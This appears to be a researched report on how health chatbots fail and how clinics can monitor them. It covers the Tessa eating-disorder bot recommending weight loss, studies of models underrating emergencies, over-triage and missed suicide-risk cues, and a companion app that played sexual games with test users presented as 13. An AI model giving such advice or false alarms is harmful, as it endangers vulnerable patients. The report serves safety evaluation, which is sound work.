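| March 31, 2023 | NEDA tells its helpline volunteers that the helpline will close and that it will expand its use of Tessa |
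| Late May 2023 | Sharon Maxwell, who has had an eating disorder, publicises Tessa's advice on losing weight |
| May 30, 2023 | NEDA takes Tessa offline |

Maxwell asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders. During the conversation, Tessa recommended that she track her calories, weigh herself every day and aim to lose one to two pounds a week. A psychologist who then tried Tessa told The Wall Street Journal that it gave her the same weight-loss target. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse, though it can be reasonable for someone who needs to lose weight for their health.

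NEDA and Cass disagree about who approved the change. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had told NEDA about it and NEDA would not have approved it. Both statements could be true if the contract allowed upgrades without notice.

In *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (VentureBeat, 2023), Thompson said that traffic had risen by 600% and that some people were trying to trick Tessa, but that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages were "off messaging". That is about 25 messages, and the percentage is a poor guide to the risk for someone who asked about food. If 100 of the messages had been questions about losing weight, and all 25 bad replies had been to those questions, the failure rate for them would have been one in four. Cass apologised and told HuffPost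 that "even one message is too many".

The original Tessa used an AI component to judge whether a message was positive or negative, and *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that it was therefore never truly rule-based. But people had written all of its replies, so NEDA could have read every sentence Tessa might send, which was no longer possible once the new feature was added.

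### What change control would have caught

NEDA's evidence for Tessa came from a clinical trial of the closed version. Once Cass let a model write answers, the trial no longer covered everything Tessa might tell a user. A clinic should treat a system changed in this way as a new product, even if the supplier calls it an upgrade.

The scripted Tessa had a limited number of replies, so a simple program could have detected the change by comparing each outgoing message with the approved list, ignoring details such as the user's name. It would have flagged the first generated answer in 2022, months before Maxwell's conversation.

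The log should also store the source of each reply. Rauws said the advice about snacks in October 2022 came from Tessa's script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, said her team had not written it. A record of the script line, its author and the date it was added would have settled the disagreement.

Rauws said that Cass's feature drew only on authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to its answers. Neither safeguard would stop standard weight-loss advice, which is easy to find in such sources. A better safeguard would have been to send Tessa a few dozen questions about dieting and have an eating-disorder specialist read the answers. The contract should also have required a switch to restore the old version and NEDA's written approval for any new way of producing replies.

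Wysa, which now runs generative AI inside a deterministic framework, shows that a fixed structure does not prevent harmful responses. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* describes tests in 2026 with invented teenage users. The app celebrated eating-disorder behaviour and played sexual games with users presented as 13-year-olds, and the testers rated its risk "unacceptable". The rating applies only to the consumer app, not to the version for schools and health boards, and does not identify which component failed.

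### When people and models misunderstand each other

An end-to-end model can answer questions that no script covers, but its users may still make poor decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised study with 1,298 British adults. Each person read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, then listed possible conditions and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

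| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The fourth group did significantly better than the people with language models at naming a relevant condition, and about as well at choosing what to do.

In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the team read closely, the user's first message left out details the model needed, and only seven of those users supplied more later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but many users left it out of their final answer. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

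A rule that requires the system to ask certain questions would help with the missing details, but it would not make people act on good advice. Bean and colleagues also found that tests with simulated users gave better results than tests with real people and were poor predictors of the real results. Developers therefore need to test with real people to find this failure before launch. The three models date from 2024, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But more medical knowledge alone would not close the gap, because the models could already name a relevant condition in nearly every case.

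### How often chatbots misjudge urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. The company said the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", as Healthcare Brew (2026) reports, but many people consult chatbots before deciding whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch, using 60 written cases, each in 16 versions (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). The system ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. In 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases (65%), it rated the urgency too high, mostly by one level.

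The 52% comes from only two conditions, asthma attacks and a dangerous complication of diabetes called ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test with strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, the system made no such errors in 128 responses. In one asthma case, it described a blood result as an early sign of failing breathing and then explained the danger away. A second program could look for replies that name a serious warning sign but do not recommend urgent care.

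How testers collect the answers also affects the rate. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the standard versions of the same cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original test required models to answer with one of four letters and did not let them ask questions. In that format, the models rated the urgency too low in 17% of their responses to emergency cases. When the team reworded the cases as patients might and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. With the patient wording and a one-letter answer, it was 21%.

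Every free answer counted as an error still recommended care within 24 to 48 hours, and many also said to go to the emergency department if a glucose test was high or breathing got worse. A clinician who checked two of these answers considered them safe. Most of the difference between 50% and 21% may therefore come from reducing a conditional plan to a single category. The models also had no way to get the glucose result before answering.

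Later models seem to do better, although the tests used different cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems.

| Model | High-risk cases rated too low | All cases rated too high |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 (8%) | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 (16%) | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 (22%) | 7.3% |

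With 50 cases, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be between about 2% and 19%. A good average may also depend on the mix of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models reached 89% accuracy, but half the cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%.

Sending too many people to hospital is also a failure, and a test that counts only missed emergencies won't detect it. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, recognised 26 of 28 emergencies but gave the right rating to only 13 of the 28 least urgent cases.

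Rules may help reduce such false alarms. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, describe a hybrid in which a model selects a guideline for telephone nurses and answers its questions, and the first "yes" determines the advice. The hybrid was right in 95% of cases, compared with 47% for a language model alone. On a subset of 50 scenarios, it rated the urgency too high in at most 2%, compared with up to 50% for the alternatives. The system worked from short intake notes, so the test did not include the misunderstandings that Bean and colleagues found in real conversations.

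### Crisis recognition over a long conversation

ChatGPT Health has a separate guardrail for suicidal users, a banner with a link to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it appeared for only 4 of 14 cases. In one case, a man had thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared for all 16 versions of his message without blood test results, but for none of the 16 that included normal results. A developer can find such faults by adding irrelevant details to a message and checking whether the guardrail still works.

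A good response to a crisis also needs more than a banner. *Large language models for late-life depression* checked whether replies to a crisis contained everything they should. ChatGPT's replies did in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini's in 8 and Doubao's in 4.

Many people do not disclose a crisis in their first message, so recent tests use whole conversations. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes VERA-MH, an open-source test in which simulated users differ in risk level and in how openly they talk about it. Three clinicians rated 90 of these conversations without knowing whether GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro had written the replies.

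The scoring deserves as much attention as the conversations. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) uses conversations of 20 turns and scores a chatbot on the turns that contain a risk. Each recognised turn counts as 1 and each partly recognised turn as 0.5. An average of 0.15 is enough for the verdict "partially recognized". Suppose a conversation has ten risky turns, and the chatbot recognises one, partly recognises another and misses eight:

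(1 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.15

The chatbot gets the middle verdict even though it misses eight out of ten turns. A clinic should look at individual turns, especially those in which the user mentions a plan.

Testers should also report how late a system responds to risk, because a system that responds eight turns late would still pass a test that scores only the whole conversation. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a system that monitors the whole conversation for risk. The system agreed almost perfectly with human annotators on whether a conversation contained risk, but it was less sensitive when compared with them turn by turn. The annotators agreed on the turn where the risk began in only 61.3% of the conversations where at least two of them found a risk.

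### Why counts of failures mislead

These cases cannot show which design fails most often. When a team finds a bad decision in a rule-based system, they can usually identify the rule responsible and search the log for every other patient it affected. With an end-to-end model, they may find only the conversation that somebody complained about. If each system gave bad advice to 20 patients, and staff traced 16 of these cases in the rule-based system but only five in the other, the rule-based system would appear about three times as dangerous.

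The published evidence on the two designs is also uneven. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found four prospective studies of triage tools with real patients. All four tested rule-based tools, whose advice was not urgent enough in 2% to 17.2% of cases, and none assessed adverse events. Most error rates for language models come from written cases rather than real patients, and well-known chatbots attract more outside testers than a small clinic's scripted system. For a fair comparison, clinicians would review equal-sized random samples of conversations from both designs and report harmful replies per 1,000 conversations.

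### A monitoring procedure

A clinic can combine four kinds of check, whichever design it uses.

**Clinicians review a sample every month.** In the previous section's example, a random sample of 300 from 10,000 conversations would probably miss all ten that went badly. If those ten were missed emergencies, a deliberately oversensitive search for words such as "chest", "pills" or "can't breathe" might flag 200 conversations, including eight of the ten. Reviewing those 200 and a random 100 of the rest would take about the same effort as reviewing the original sample, but would find about eight of the emergencies. The random sample is still necessary because, over time, it shows what the search misses.

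Reviewers also need enough time. Each of Tessa's reviewers read 4,000 to 5,000 lines a month in two hours or less, which is under two seconds a line. That may be enough for a script the reviewer knows well, but not for generated medical advice.

**The program tracks how often it locks, asks for clarification or escalates.** A change in either direction needs an explanation.

| Signal | A rise could mean | A fall could mean |
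|---|---|---|
| Locked doses | More patients with new symptoms, or symptoms that the model invented | Symptoms that the model no longer records |
| Clarifying questions | Confusing wording, or worse speech recognition | Better understanding, or more guessing |
| Escalations | More emergencies, or more false alarms | Fewer emergencies, or more missed ones |

Some weekly variation in escalations is due to chance. If 4% of 5,000 weekly conversations normally lead to an escalation, the expected number is 200, and about 95% of weeks should fall between 172 and 228. If a week falls outside that range, its conversations are worth reading. Clinicians should also record which escalations were unnecessary, because staff who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

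**The developer repeats the tests after every change to the model, prompts, rules or speech recogniser.** The test set should include every past failure in several wordings, and the developer should run each case several times. Consistent answers can still be wrong. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, found that a model still underrated urgent warning signs after settings that reduced randomness had made its answers more repeatable. Some tests should let the model ask questions and receive scripted answers, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend. Before a major change, the developer should also test with members of the public.

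**The clinic should decide in advance when to stop the system.** It should switch off the function responsible after one confirmed case of a dangerous dose or of advice against emergency care. Other failures need a threshold. Suppose the clinic tolerates a miss rate of 2% among emergencies, reviews 50 emergencies a month and pauses the system if it missed three or more. This rule would pause a system with a 2% miss rate in about 8% of months, and one with a 10% miss rate in about 89%. The unnecessary pauses are acceptable if patients have somewhere else to go. NEDA switched Tessa off within a day of receiving Maxwell's screenshots, but it was already closing its helpline. A clinic should name the person who can stop the system at night, and keep a staffed telephone line or an earlier, tested version ready to take over.
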